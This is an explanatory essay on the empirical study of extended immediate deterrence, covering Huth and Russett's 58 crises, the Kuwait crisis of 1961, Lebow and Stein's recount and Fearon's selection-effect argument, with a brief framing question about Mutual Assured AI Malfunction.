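# When Threats Deter Attacks: The Evidence from Crises and What It Implies for Threats Against a Rival's AI Development

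## What is an immediate deterrence crisis?

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep another state from doing something. When it works, it usually works without a confrontation. A government keeps an army and signs treaties, and states that might have attacked it decide not to. An immediate deterrence crisis is the less common case in which a government makes a threat anyway, another government answers with a threat of its own, and the first has to decide whether to go ahead.

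Since the 1980s, political scientists have collected such crises and tested what distinguishes successful answering threats from failed ones. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett assembled 58 crises from 1885 to 1983. Each has three roles. The *challenger* threatens to attack or to change the status quo. The *protégé* is the state or territory under threat, and the *defender* is the outside state that answers the challenger on the protégé's behalf.

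Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, breaks an immediate deterrence crisis into four decisions. The challenger first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the defender either makes a counterthreat or stays out. If the defender makes a counterthreat, the challenger either acts on its threat or backs off. If the challenger acts, the defender either fights or gives way. Fearon grants that real crises involve more governments and more channels between them, but the sequence is easy to follow in the quarrel over Kuwait in the summer of 1961.

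### Iraq, Kuwait and Britain in 1961

On 19 June 1961 Britain and Kuwait exchanged notes replacing an 1899 agreement that had given Britain control of Kuwait's foreign relations and implied British military protection. The British government announced the exchange in Parliament the same day, according to Hansard (1961), the official record of debates. Under one clause, reprinted in Hansard (1966), Britain remained ready to help Kuwait if Kuwait asked.

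The challenge came six days later, when Abdul Karim Qasim, who had seized power in Iraq in 1958, denounced the arrangement at a press conference and declared Kuwait part of Iraq. Reports of Iraqi troop movements followed. *Circular Telegram From the Department of State*, a summary for American embassies from about 30 June, described the movements as unconfirmed and added that Iraq's foreign minister had promised not to use force. The State Department still worried that Qasim had left himself a choice between force and a "heavy loss of prestige".

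Britain made its counterthreat in stages. On 28 June the foreign secretary, Lord Home, told the House of Lords that the government had assured Kuwait's ruler of its support (Hansard). British ships and equipment were already on their way to the Gulf, but the government tried to keep this quiet, and forces can't deter a challenger that doesn't know about them. The ruler formally asked for military help on 30 June. On 1 July British troops entered Kuwait, and the Foreign Office announced this and said it hoped they would not have to fight. Smith (1961), in *Message From the National Security Council Executive Secretary*, told the White House that Britain expected to have enough forces in or near Kuwait within a day to handle any Iraqi move.

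Iraq did not attack, so Britain never faced the last of the four decisions.

It is unclear whether the landing deterred an invasion. Fearon lists Kuwait among the successes, which fits the outcome. But Mobley (2001), in *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s*, examined declassified British files and found only weak evidence that an invasion was imminent. In March 1961 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had judged the Iraqi army capable of little more than keeping order at home. The alarm in late June came from human sources who described tanks moving south. Air force photographic flights, often through severe haze, failed to find the tanks. On 10 July, according to Hansard, a government spokesman, Godber, told the Commons that there was "definite information" about a tank regiment, but in mid-August the committee said only that it had no confirmation of the move. In January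 1963 Qasim said he had held back so as not to spill Arab blood, according to Al Majalla's *29 years before Saddam invaded Kuwait, another Iraqi leader tried but failed*. He might have said this whether the British had deterred him or he had never meant to invade. British files alone can't settle the question, because it depends on what the Iraqi leadership intended.

### Four distinctions

The Kuwait case illustrates the difference between general and immediate deterrence. *General deterrence* holds when potential challengers make no challenge because they expect resistance. *Immediate deterrence* is the attempt to stop an attack after somebody has made a challenge. Fearon takes these terms from the political scientist Patrick Morgan and ties each to a decision in his sequence. General deterrence fails when the challenger makes a threat, and immediate deterrence fails when the challenger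 acts despite the counterthreat. On that reading, general deterrence failed on 25 June, less than a week after Britain had published its promise, and immediate deterrence then held. It is less clear whether general deterrence was working in the quiet years before 1961. British protection may have kept Iraq from pressing its claim, or Iraqi governments may have been occupied with other matters.

Britain was protecting someone else, which makes this *extended deterrence*. If Iraq had threatened British territory, Britain would have been practicing *direct deterrence*. The difference matters because challengers rarely doubt that a state will fight for its own territory, but they nearly always have some doubt that it will fight for a neighbor or a client.

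*Compellence* means using a threat to make a state act, or to make it stop what it is already doing. If Iraqi troops had already been in Kuwait City and Britain had demanded that they leave, the demand would have been compellent. The distinction between deterrence and compellence isn't always clear in practice. In Fearon's model, deterrent responses include a defender's declaration, after the challenger has begun to change the situation, that it will restore the old one. This is effectively compellence. Iraq's claim also had a compellent side, since it required Kuwait to give up its independence.

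### The challenger's decision

By early July Qasim had to choose between attacking and holding back. If he attacked, Britain might fight, or it might give way and let him have Kuwait, an outcome known in the models as capitulation. The attack's appeal depended on how much he valued each outcome and how likely he thought Britain was to fight.

In 2006 Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, wrote this choice down as a rule. Let p be the chance, in the challenger's eyes, that the defender will fight, and let U stand for utility, a number for how much the challenger values an outcome. The challenger attacks if

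p × U(war) + (1 − p) × U(capitulation) > U(status quo)

The left side averages the two possible results of attacking, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that capitulation is worth 10 to the challenger, war −20 and the status quo 0. Attacking then pays if −20p + 10(1 − p) is greater than 0. That simplifies to 10 > 30p, so p must be below one third. A challenger that sees a one-in-four chance of resistance goes ahead (the average is 2.5), and one that sees an even chance does not (the average is −5). The general form of the threshold is

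p < [U(capitulation) − U(status quo)] / [U(capitulation) − U(war)]

Writers on deterrence call p the *credibility* of a threat, meaning the probability, in the other side's eyes, that a state will carry it out. In this example, a credibility of only 40 percent is enough to deter the challenger, because it would lose much more from war than it would gain if the defender capitulated. But even a perfectly credible threat would fail against a challenger that preferred war to the status quo.

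Changing the numbers one at a time shows how far the threshold can travel.

| Situation | Capitulation | War | Not attacking | Attack pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | −20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| War becomes costlier | 10 | −30 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The prize is richer | 20 | −20 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Backing off costs prestige | 10 | −20 | −5 | 1/2 |

The last row expresses the American worry about Qasim in numbers. It reflects what Fearon calls *audience costs*, the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then dropping it. Because of these costs, a challenger that threatens and then backs down is worse off than if it had never made the threat.

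A counterthreat can change the left side of the rule in two ways. Troops on the spot make war worse for the challenger, and they can also change its estimate of p. Suppose Qasim put the chance that Britain was ready to fight at 0.3 (the figure is invented; his real estimate is unknown), which made attacking barely worthwhile. Then British troops land. Suppose also that a government that meant to fight would certainly land them, while a government that was bluffing would do so only one time in four, for fear of having to pull them out in disgrace. Bayes's rule then gives a new p of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.63, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. Landing the troops is a *costly signal*, an act that conveys information because a state unwilling to fight would be less likely to take it. If bluffers landed troops just as readily, p would stay at 0.3.

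### Where the usual explanations enter

Researchers have mostly tested four explanations for why some counterthreats work: the military balance, the stakes, past conduct and alliances. The rule uses all four, some of them more than once.

The military balance affects U(war), since a challenger that expects to lose dislikes war more. It also affects p, because a defender that expects to win is more willing to fight. Huth measured three balances, each as a ratio of the defender's and protégé's strength to the challenger's. The *immediate balance*, also called the local military balance, covers the forces at the point of conflict just before fighting starts or one side retreats. The *short-term balance* covers the forces that each side can mobilize within months. The *long-term balance* covers total military and industrial capacity.

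In the Kuwait crisis, the ratios favored different sides for a time. Iraq had about 60,000 soldiers, most of them in the center and north of the country, with a single brigade group near Kuwait. Britain was the stronger power, but its forces were far away. Fearon lists Kuwait among the crises in which the short-term balance favored the defender by more than the average. Jones's *The Persian Gulf and British Defence Policy, 1956-1971* describes the British plan in force from January 1960. With four days' warning, Britain could put two battalions into Kuwait within 24 hours. Without warning, it could count on only one company the day after a request, so a quick Iraqi attack might have met almost no defenders.

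The stakes affect U(capitulation) through what the challenger hopes to gain, and Kuwait's oil income was then about $400 million a year. They also affect p through what the defender could lose, because in Signorino and Tarar's model the defender fights whenever it prefers war to capitulation. Jones notes that Kuwait supplied around half of Britain's oil, and Iraq's ruler could be expected to know roughly how much Kuwait mattered to Britain.

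Past conduct matters mainly because it affects p. In 1958, after the coup that brought Qasim to power, Britain sent 2,000 paratroopers to Jordan at its government's request, and Qasim could have taken this as a sign of how Britain would act in 1961. An earlier crisis can also make backing down worse for the challenger, if it has already retreated once and its leader fears the reaction at home to a second retreat.

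An alliance should raise p, because a defender that abandons an ally loses its reputation for keeping promises as well as the protégé. It may also make war more damaging for the challenger by adding prepared forces to the other side. The notes of 19 June were *ex ante* information, available before the first challenge, because they were public before Qasim spoke. The troops of 1 July were *ex post* information, which appears only during the crisis. Anything a challenger knows in advance can influence whether it starts a crisis as well as how the crisis ends. This produces a distortion called a *selection effect*, which can even reverse the expected effect of an alliance.

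### From the rule to the statistics

Researchers can't look up Qasim's value of p in an archive, so they measure things that should affect p or the utilities, such as the ratio of forces, and test whether crisis outcomes vary with them. The outcome takes only two values, usually 1 if deterrence succeeded and 0 if it failed. A straight line fitted to data like these can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logit and probit models avoid this by multiplying each explanatory factor by a coefficient, adding up the results, and passing the sum through an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible.

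Probit takes its curve from the normal distribution. Signorino and Tarar subtract the defender's observable utility for capitulation from its observable utility for war, divide the difference by a measure of everyone's uncertainty, and use the probit curve to convert the result into p. A difference of zero gives p = 0.5. A positive difference moves p toward 1, and greater uncertainty moves it back toward 0.5.

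Logit works with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and its coefficients are easier to interpret. In a logit equation that Fearon reports for the 58 crises, the immediate balance has a coefficient of 1.28. If the other factors in the equation stay the same, one more unit of the ratio, such as going from equal forces to a two-to-one advantage for the defender's side, multiplies the odds of success by roughly 3.6 (e, about 2.718, raised to the power 1.28).

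Multiplying a defender's odds of success by 3.6 raises the probability of success by an amount that depends on where it started. If the probability was 50 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 3.6 and the probability rises to about 78 percent. If it was 80 percent, it rises only to about 94 percent.

The *standard error* of a coefficient measures how much the estimate would typically vary across different sets of 58 crises of the same kind. For the immediate balance it is 0.63. A conventional 95 percent margin extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.05 to 2.5. An extra unit of local strength could therefore multiply the defender's odds of success by anything from about 1.05 to about 12. In a crisis that starts at an even chance, that would raise the defender's chance of success to somewhere between 51 and 92 percent. The estimate is statistically significant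 by the usual standard, but only narrowly, because the margin barely excludes zero.

The margin is this wide because the equation estimates eight numbers, seven coefficients and a constant, from only 58 crises. Deterrence failed in just 24 of them, which is three failures for each number estimated. Strong defenders may also differ from weak ones in other ways, which leaves few crises that isolate the effect of the balance of forces. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so halving this one would take about 232 crises, four times as many as occurred in nearly a century.

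Signorino and Tarar raise another problem with ordinary logit and probit, which more data would not fix. In the worked example, the challenger attacks when p is below one third, so the probability of war rises from zero as the defender becomes more credible. Above one third, the challenger holds back and the probability of war drops to zero again. An ordinary logit, with the factor entered in the usual way, can't fit this pattern because it can slope in only one direction. Signorino and Tarar instead use the game itself as the statistical model. This is an improvement, but their version begins after both sides have made their threats, so it can't remove selection effects from the choice to start a crisis.

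Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, rival states would deter one another from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Which of the factors in the challenger's decision would strengthen or weaken such a threat, and how far does evidence from 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 apply to it?

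## How are successes and failures counted?

Huth and Russett count Kuwait in 1961 as a success for Britain, although nobody has established that Iraq meant to invade. The same doubt applies to many of the other successes they count. An attack leaves plenty of evidence, but when no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether the threat prevented one or nobody had planned one. Using different rules to decide, researchers have put the success rate as high as 59 percent and as low as 20 percent.

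### From 17 crises to 58

Russett began the count in 1963 with 17 crises between 1935 and 1961. In each, a major power openly threatened a smaller state, and another power had either indicated beforehand that it would protect that state or committed itself in time to prevent an attack. Russett accepted an official statement about using force as an indication even if it was ambiguous, and he accepted a supply of arms or military advisers too. He excluded the Covenant of the League of Nations because it didn't single out a defender. For him, deterrence succeeded if the challenger didn't attack and the defender didn't have to fight. By that rule, it succeeded in 6 of the 17 crises, or 35 percent.

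Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, extended the period to 1900–1980 and the list to 54 crises. They searched existing lists of wars and disputes, earlier case studies, the index of the New York Times and the news digest Keesing's. They left out confrontations in which one of the two threats was missing. For example, the United States had made no overt threat on South Korea's behalf before the North Korean attack of 1950, and the Soviet Union made no overt threat against Iran in 1979.

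Four years later, Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, tested his hypotheses on the list of 58 crises from 1885 to 1983, which has 34 successes and 24 failures. The revision added some crises and removed others. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, explained that they removed some because the defender had made its thre threat only after serious fighting had begun, and others because new evidence indicated that the challenger had never intended to attack. They also dropped the Ethiopian crisis of 1935 because they had come to think that Britain issued just one verbal threat to Italy, and that British naval movements in the Mediterranean were a precaution in case Italy attacked the fleet.

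The rise from 35 to 59 percent doesn't mean deterrence improved, because the two lists cover different years and Russett's first list included only major powers as challengers, so it would have excluded Iraq in 1961.

### The coding rules

A crisis counts among the 58 only if each side made an observable threat, in words or in military movements. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, shows how the July crisis of 1914 fits this scheme. Austria-Hungary and Germany threatened Serbia, Russia mobilized on Serbia's behalf, Austria-Hungary and Germany attacked anyway, and Russia fought. The crisis therefore counts as a failure of immediate deterrence that ended in war. The "challenger" is whichever state makes the first threat or military move, even if its motives are defensive, so the label doesn't imply blame.

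Huth and Russett's rule on intent is loose. Somebody in the challenger's political or military elite had to be recommending or considering force, and the state's actions or statements had to show this. They deliberately did not rate how serious the challenger was. For the Turkish crisis of 1946, they judged that the Soviet Union's verbal threats and the military movements reported by British intelligence were "consistent with a possible intention to use force". They considered Turkish and American officials' beliefs about Soviet intentions irrelevant to the coding.

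Under their rules, deterrence fails if the challenger uses force that causes deaths above a threshold of 200 to 250, or if the defender makes substantial concessions under the threat of force. If neither happens, the crisis counts as a success.

The death threshold also separates deterrence from compellence. If the fighting has already passed the threshold when the defender makes its threat, Huth and Russett treat the threat as compellence, an attempt to stop an attack in progress, and exclude the case. If deaths are still below the threshold, the crisis can count as deterrence even when the challenger is already using force. In the crisis of 1902–03, German warships had attacked Venezuela by the time the United States concentrated its fleet in the Caribbean, but Huth and Russett kept the case because few people had died. They counted Israel's threats against Syria in 1970 as a success, even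 though Syrian forces had intervened in Jordan, because the deaths stayed below the threshold.

None of these rules depends on why the challenger held back. The political scientist Patrick Morgan, whose definition Huth and Russett otherwise followed, had required that the challenger's leaders hold back mainly because of the threat of retaliation. Huth and Russett dropped this requirement in 1984 because, they argued, nobody can make that judgment definitively. They added that they were satisfied that the threat was largely responsible in every case that met their other criteria. They relied on this assurance to count crises without an attack as successful threats, and other researchers have found it the hardest part of the design to accept.

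### Lebow and Stein's recount

In *Deterrence*, the political scientists Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined 67 cases from the 1984 and 1988 lists. They researched and coded each crisis themselves, had their students do so independently, and met with the students to settle discrepancies. They accepted 10 cases as real deterrence encounters and counted at most two of those as successes.

The two sides agreed on the definition of extended immediate deterrence but disagreed about the evidence needed to show that a case met it. Troops can move for many reasons, so Lebow and Stein did not accept troop movements as proof that a government meant to attack. They wanted "multiple streams of evidence interpreted in context", which in practice meant documents and the work of historians. By Fearon's count, they rejected 43 cases for lacking persuasive evidence that the challenger intended to attack, a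 credible effort by the defender to stop it, or both. For Turkey in 1946, they cited histories that describe the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic and report that Turkey understood it that way. In the Kuwait case, they thought Qasim was probably bluffing.

The counts of 34 out of 58 and 2 out of 10 come from slightly different lists of crises. Lebow and Stein began with an earlier version of the data and assessed only 51 of the final 58 crises. Huth and Russett also accept neither of Lebow and Stein's two successes. They exclude the American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, because the United States threatened to cut off economic aid and didn't mention force. They count Egypt's attempt to protect Syria from Israel in May 1967 as a failure, since Israel attacked Syria in June. So there is no crisis in which both pairs of researchers agree that a military threat worked.

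In their reply, Huth and Russett conceded that intent is an important problem but criticized how Lebow and Stein had handled it. They mainly objected that Lebow and Stein had judged how serious each challenger was without written rules that were set independently of the known outcome and applied the same way to every case. The documents aren't available for a number of the crises, yet according to Huth and Russett, Lebow and Stein found the challenger's intentions uncertain in only one case, Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West Irian in 1962. This is also hard to reconcile with the "considerable uncertainty" about Qasim that Lebow and Stein report in their own case summaries.

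The rules need to be independent of the outcome because intent is easier to prove when the challenger attacks. If a threat stops the challenger, proof that it intended to attack has to come from an archive, which may be closed or may never have held a record of a clear decision. A made-up example shows how the measured success rate can be too high or too low. Suppose there are 60 crises. In 40 of them the challenger will attack unless something stops it, and counterthreats stop half of these, so the true success rate among serious challengers is 50 percent. In the other 20 the challenger is bluffing. A researcher who counts every crisis without an attack as a success finds 40 successes in 60 crises, or 67 percent, because the bluffers look as if they had been deterred. A researcher who requires proof of intent can include all 20 attackers. If the archives contain proof of intent for only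 5 of the 20 serious challengers that were stopped, this researcher finds 5 successes in 25 crises, or 20 percent.

Lebow and Stein's procedure was less lopsided than this, because they threw out failures as well as successes. Still, it is hard to see how they could have avoided the problem without the written rules that Huth and Russett asked for.

Huth and Russett also objected that Lebow and Stein counted a case only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve to act. Resolve is supposed to be one of the things that make threats work, and a researcher who requires it at the start can't test whether it does. Fearon goes further and argues that we should expect more failures in a sample limited to credible threats, because of which challengers choose to face such threats.

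I think Huth and Russett have the better of this argument, but not by as much as they suggest.

 

They did not treat intent consistently. In 1988 they said they had consulted diplomatic historians and country experts to separate bluffs from true intentions, and they removed cases in which the challenger turned out to have had no real intention of attacking. In 1990 they argued that bluffs and probes belong in the sample. It is therefore unclear how many of the 58 cases are bluffs.

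### Serbia in 1912 and 1913

Researchers can disagree about whether a crisis should be counted at all. In the 1912 crisis that followed Serbia's gains in the Balkan Wars, Serbia is classed as the challenger, Austria-Hungary as the protégé and Germany as the defender. Lebow and Stein reject the case because, in their reading, Serbian officials "never contemplated attacking Austria". If they are right, Germany had no attack to deter, and Serbia's restraint is not evidence that German threats worked.

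Both sides can agree on what happened in the 1913 case. Serbian troops occupied northern Albania, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, and the troops left. Lebow and Stein code this as successful compellence, since the troops were already in Albania when Austria-Hungary made the threat. On this coding, the case doesn't belong in a study of deterrence, even though the threat worked.

Huth and Russett answer that the case also involved deterrence. Under their rules, Serbia is the challenger, Albania the protégé and Austria-Hungary the defender. An occupation is not yet a failure of deterrence while deaths stay below the threshold, and a threat can still prevent a larger use of force. Serbia withdrew, so the crisis would count as a success.

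Disputes of this second kind hardly affect the overall rate. Lebow and Stein list eight cases that they consider compellence, five successes and three failures. Removing these from the 58 crises would leave 29 successes in 50, or 58 percent. Nearly all of the gap between 59 and 20 percent comes from the disagreement over intent.

Researchers have reclassified other crises for other reasons. The table includes one coding from Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whose 1974 book on American deterrence policy preceded both data sets.

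| Crisis | Huth and Russett | Other coding | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Failure | Partial success at first, later failure (Lebow and Stein) | Whether concessions that avert an attack count as failure |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Success | Failure (George and Smoke) | Which Soviet actions the United States was trying to deter |
| Kuwait, 1961 | Success | Not a deterrence encounter (Lebow and Stein) | Whether Iraq was bluffing |
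| Israel and Syria, 1967 | Failure | Short-lived success (Lebow and Stein) | How long the challenger must hold back |
| Syria and Jordan, 1970 | Success | Compellence (Lebow and Stein) | Whether the attack had already begun |

### Compromise as a third outcome

Munich is hard to classify under any scheme with only two outcomes. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France seems to have helped dissuade him, but they also let him have the Sudetenland. Fearon says that threats deterred an imminent attack while concessions bought it off. Whether that counts as a success depends on how large a concession must be to outweigh preventing a war, and the theory behind the data doesn't specify this.

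Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, dealt with this by adding compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. She also tightened the criteria for an immediate deterrent threat and assembled a new data set for 1895–1985 rather than just reanalyzing the 58 cases.

Adding the third category changed the results. Of the three outcomes, only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. More powerful states were less likely to give in, and alliances predicted behavior more reliably than earlier researchers had assumed.

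The extra category matters because how compromises are counted can change the conclusion drawn from the same crises. In an invented example, 20 crises have weak defenders and 20 have strong ones. The weak defenders have 8 successes, 2 compromises and 10 failures, and the strong ones have 8 successes, 8 compromises and 4 failures. If compromises count as successes, the success rate is 50 percent for weak defenders and 80 percent for strong ones. If they count as failures, the rate is 40 percent for both, and strength appears to make no difference. Such differences in counting could explain some of the disagreement in the older literature about military power, but it would take a case-by-case comparison of the data sets to show how much.

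Other researchers have changed the outcome measured or the cases studied without redoing the count. Signorino and Tarar kept the 58 crises but split the 24 failures by whether the defender gave way or fought. *Escalation of Great Power Disputes* is a data set of disputes from 1816 to 1984 in which one great power threatened force or built up its forces for a conflict and another responded with a counterthreat. It measures how far each dispute escalated. Its list of great powers has only nine states, so it excludes challengers like Iraq.

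### What 59 percent can mean

In 34 of 58 crises, the challenger used little or no force after the counterthreat, and the defender made no large concession. This figure isn't the success rate of deterrence in general, because the data exclude potential challengers that were too worried to make a threat.

The 59 percent success rate also doesn't measure how much the counterthreats achieved. To measure that, we would need to know what share of the same challengers would have held back if the defenders had made no threats. If 30 percent would have held back anyway, the threats added 29 percentage points. If 59 percent would have, the threats had no net effect, and if 70 percent would have, they provoked more attacks than they prevented. Nobody observes this share, and even in a single case it is hard to judge whether the challenger would have held back anyway. In the West Irian dispute, Indonesia's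 president threatened to use force, but his army chief warned that an invasion would not be possible before the middle of 1962, and the two sides reached a settlement before the army thought it was ready. Indonesia's restraint up to that point may have had little to do with Dutch threats.

Huth and Russett's rules exclude confrontations in which no defender made a counterthreat. Comparing the 58 crises with those confrontations would help only a little, because defenders choose where to make threats. They may stay silent when the protégé matters little to them or when they don't see the attack coming, and either reason could by itself affect the outcome. South Korea was invaded in 1950 without an overt American threat to protect it, but this doesn't show whether a threat would have prevented the invasion.

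A threat can also prevent concessions, not only attacks. Fearon points out that war is costly, so even a serious challenger would rather have its demands met without one. Suppose that Qasim was bluffing in 1961. If Britain had stayed out, Kuwait might still have offered him money, territory or influence to make the danger go away. British troops would then have prevented those concessions, even though Iraq never planned to invade. This is a good reason to keep some bluffs in the count, although Lebow and Stein would discard them all. It also makes the missing number harder to estimate, because a researcher would have to know what the protégé would have conceded as well as what the challenger would have done.

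Comparisons within the data are more reliable than the overall success rate, because a difference between strong and weak defenders can still be informative if bluffs inflate the number of successes equally in both groups. Huth and Russett report that their statistical model classified 78 percent of outcomes correctly in the 1984 version and 84 percent in the 1988 version, whereas guessing "success" every time would be right in 59 percent of the 58 crises. They also found that the model still predicted fairly well after they granted several of Lebow and Stein's concerns about coding. Signorino and Tarar's model classifies 93 percent of cases correctly across three outcomes, but it has 21 coefficients estimated from 58 crises, and a model that flexible will fit past cases well even if it would do poorly on new ones.

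These tests rely on largely the same judgments about what happened in each crisis, so their agreement can't confirm those judgments. Bluffs may also be unevenly spread across crises. A government that is only bluffing to see what it can get has good reason to threaten a protégé whose defender seems unlikely to fight. If many did so, the data will overstate how often such defenders deter attacks.

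## Why can credible threats fail more often in a crisis?

Fearon argues that if challengers consider how a defender is likely to respond before they start a crisis, most of those who challenge a firm defender will be prepared for war, and a counterthreat won't stop them even if they believe it. Defenders whose resolve is in doubt attract opportunists, who give up easily. So in the crises that do occur, credible counterthreats may fail more often than doubtful ones.

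### Hidden motives

In 1994 Fearon modeled the four decisions from the Kuwait example as a game. Each government knows how bad a war would be for itself but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. Each outcome has a value for each side, measured against the status quo, which is set at zero.

| How the crisis ends | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | Zero | Zero |
| No response, challenger drops its threat anyway | Small cost | Small benefit |
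| No response, challenger acts, defender gives way | Gains the prize | Loses the prize |
| No response, challenger acts, defender fights | Its value for war | Its value for war |
| Counterthreat, challenger backs down | Pays an audience cost | Gains a foreign policy success |
| Counterthreat, challenger acts, defender backs down | Gains the prize and a bonus for defying the defender | Loses the prize and pays an audience cost |
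| Counterthreat, challenger acts, defender fights | War, made worse by the defender's preparations | War, made better by its own preparations |

A counterthreat can work only if the challenger was unsure whether the defender would resist. A challenger that foresaw resistance would make a threat only if it was willing to fight, so the counterthreat would fail.

Under uncertainty, what a government does depends on how much it would mind a war. Challengers that would mind it most never make a threat. Others probe, threatening and then retreating if the defender responds, and the least reluctant go on to attack. Likewise, some defenders stay out, some bluff and some fight.

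A challenger can learn from a defender's response because responding is riskier for a bluffer. Suppose the protégé is worth 10 to the defender, and the audience cost and the value of a foreign policy success are also 10. A defender that won't fight loses 10 by staying silent. If it makes a counterthreat, it loses 20 if the challenger acts anyway and gains 10 if the challenger retreats. Bluffing is therefore better than silence only if the chance of a retreat is above one third. A defender that prefers war to conceding doesn't risk the audience cost of backing down, so it is more likely to respond, and a challenger that sees a response should raise its estimate of p, the chance that the defender will fight. The challenger can also learn from silence. In Fearon's game, a challenger that meets no response always acts, and the defender never fights.

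The rest of the argument depends on the challenger's estimate, before the crisis, of how likely the defender is to prefer fighting to conceding. The defender prefers fighting if its loss from war would be less than the prize is worth. Fearon assumes that this loss is equally likely to be any value from zero to some maximum. If the maximum is 10, the chance that the defender prefers fighting is 90 percent for a prize worth 9 and 30 percent for a prize worth 3.

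### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 potential challengers, 10 attack whatever happens. The other 90 are opportunists. Each gains 1 if the defender stays out, but backs down and loses an amount c if the defender resists. The values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 3, so a third of the opportunists would lose less than 1, a third between 1 and 2, and a third more than 2. For simplicity, no defender that resists is bluffing.

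An opportunist makes a challenge if its average result is better than nothing:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × c > 0, or c < (1 − p) / p

Suppose resistance is 90 percent likely. An opportunist then challenges only if c is below 0.11, which is true of about 3 of the 90. Together with the ten determined states, that makes about 13 challengers. A counterthreat stops only the opportunists, who are 25 percent of the challengers. If resistance is only 30 percent likely, the limit on c rises to 2.33 and 70 opportunists challenge. A counterthreat would then stop 70 of 80 challengers, or 87.5 percent.

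| Chance of resistance | Opportunists who challenge (of 90) | States that make no challenge (of 100) | Challengers that a counterthreat stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 87 | 25% |
| 70% | 13 | 77 | 56% |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 75% |
| 30% | 70 | 20 | 87.5% |
| 25% or less | 90 | 0 | 90% |

The ranking reverses for general deterrence. The firm defender, with its 90 percent chance of resisting, keeps 87 of the 100 states from making any challenge, while the doubtful defender, at 30 percent, keeps only 20. Of the doubtful defender's 80 challengers, 56 meet no resistance and take what they want, compared with about one of the firm defender's 13. A protégé would rather have the firm defender, even though a researcher who looked only at counterthreats would give that defender the worse record.

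In a note to his 2002 article, Fearon explains that the firm defender's greater credibility doesn't make up for its tougher opponents because the challenger has already taken that credibility into account. The challenger expected resistance and came anyway, so it learns little from a counterthreat. The Bayes calculation from the Kuwait example shows the same thing. If bluffers make a counterthreat one time in four, a counterthreat raises p from 0.3 to 0.63 for a doubtful defender but only from 0.9 to 0.97 for a firm one. The firm defender's threat is still more credible, but it changes the challenger's estimate less.

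Fearon still expects a more credible threat to be more likely to work in a crisis when the challenger and the prize are the same. A government that already faces a challenge therefore gains nothing by looking irresolute.

The example exaggerates the gap by leaving out bluffing defenders. With the payoffs given earlier, a defender that won't fight gains from a counterthreat only if more than a third of its challengers would retreat. That would rule out bluffing where 25 percent retreat and encourage it where 87.5 percent do. Doubtful defenders would then do most of the bluffing, as Fearon argues, and this would make their counterthreats even less credible. But challengers would expect the bluffs, fewer opportunists would challenge, and the gap between the two success rates would narrow.

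Self-selection doesn't depend on the details of Fearon's game. *Uncertainty and the Role of the Pawn in Extended Deterrence* analyzes a separate game in which a challenger also starts a crisis if and only if it values the pawn (the protégé) highly enough.

### Fearon's three hypotheses

Fearon's first hypothesis concerns evidence of how much the defender cares about the protégé. Challengers can use ex ante evidence, such as an alliance treaty, to decide whether to start a crisis, so it should correlate with successful general deterrence but with failed immediate deterrence. Ex post evidence, such as troops that arrive after the challenge, can't have influenced that decision, so it should correlate with successful immediate deterrence. The conventional view is that any sign of interest should help, whenever it appears.

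The second hypothesis is about military strength. A strong defender is more likely to fight over any given issue, and this alone would link strength, like an alliance, to more frequent failure of threats in a crisis. But challengers can also choose the issue. Suppose a stronger army cuts the defender's maximum loss from war from 10 to 5. The chance that it would fight over a prize worth 3 then doubles, from 30 to 60 percent. The challenger may therefore turn to a prize worth only 1, over which the stronger defender has a 20 percent chance of fighting. Fearon expects challengers to do this often enough that strong defenders mostly face probes on minor issues, which counterthreats tend to stop.

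This prediction is the least secure of the three. Strength has two opposite effects, and the prediction holds only if its effect on the choice of issue is the larger one. Fearon derived the result formally only for a version in which the challenger's own value for war is known. The conventional prediction is also that stronger defenders succeed more often, so finding that they do can't show which explanation is right. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at what the crises were about.

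Fearon's third hypothesis is that counterthreats work less often between states that have already been through a crisis with each other. The earlier crisis showed that both cared enough about some issue to run a risk over it. A state considering a new challenge therefore expects resistance, and goes ahead only if it is fairly determined. Fearon expects this even if the defender gave in the first time, since a defender that resisted before giving in has still shown more resolve than one that never resisted. He notes that this reasoning should be checked with a model of repeated crises, because his own game is played only once.

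He found broad support for all three in the 58 crises, but the results for one of his four measures of the defender's interest, its trade with the protégé, did not match the prediction.

### The gap between the two counts

The same argument may explain why Huth and Russett found a success rate of 59 percent and Lebow and Stein found 20 percent. Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein, by requiring credible threats on both sides, excluded crises in which opportunists faced defenders whose resolve was in doubt. Counterthreats usually work in those crises.

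The worked example produces a similar drop. Suppose 100 potential challengers face firm defenders and another 100 face doubtful ones. The firm defenders make 12 counterthreats, of which 3 succeed, and the doubtful defenders make 24, of which 21 succeed. The success rate is 67 percent across all 36 counterthreats, but only 25 percent if a researcher counts just those made by firm defenders. If the researcher also counts only cases in which the challenger was determined to fight, no successes remain.

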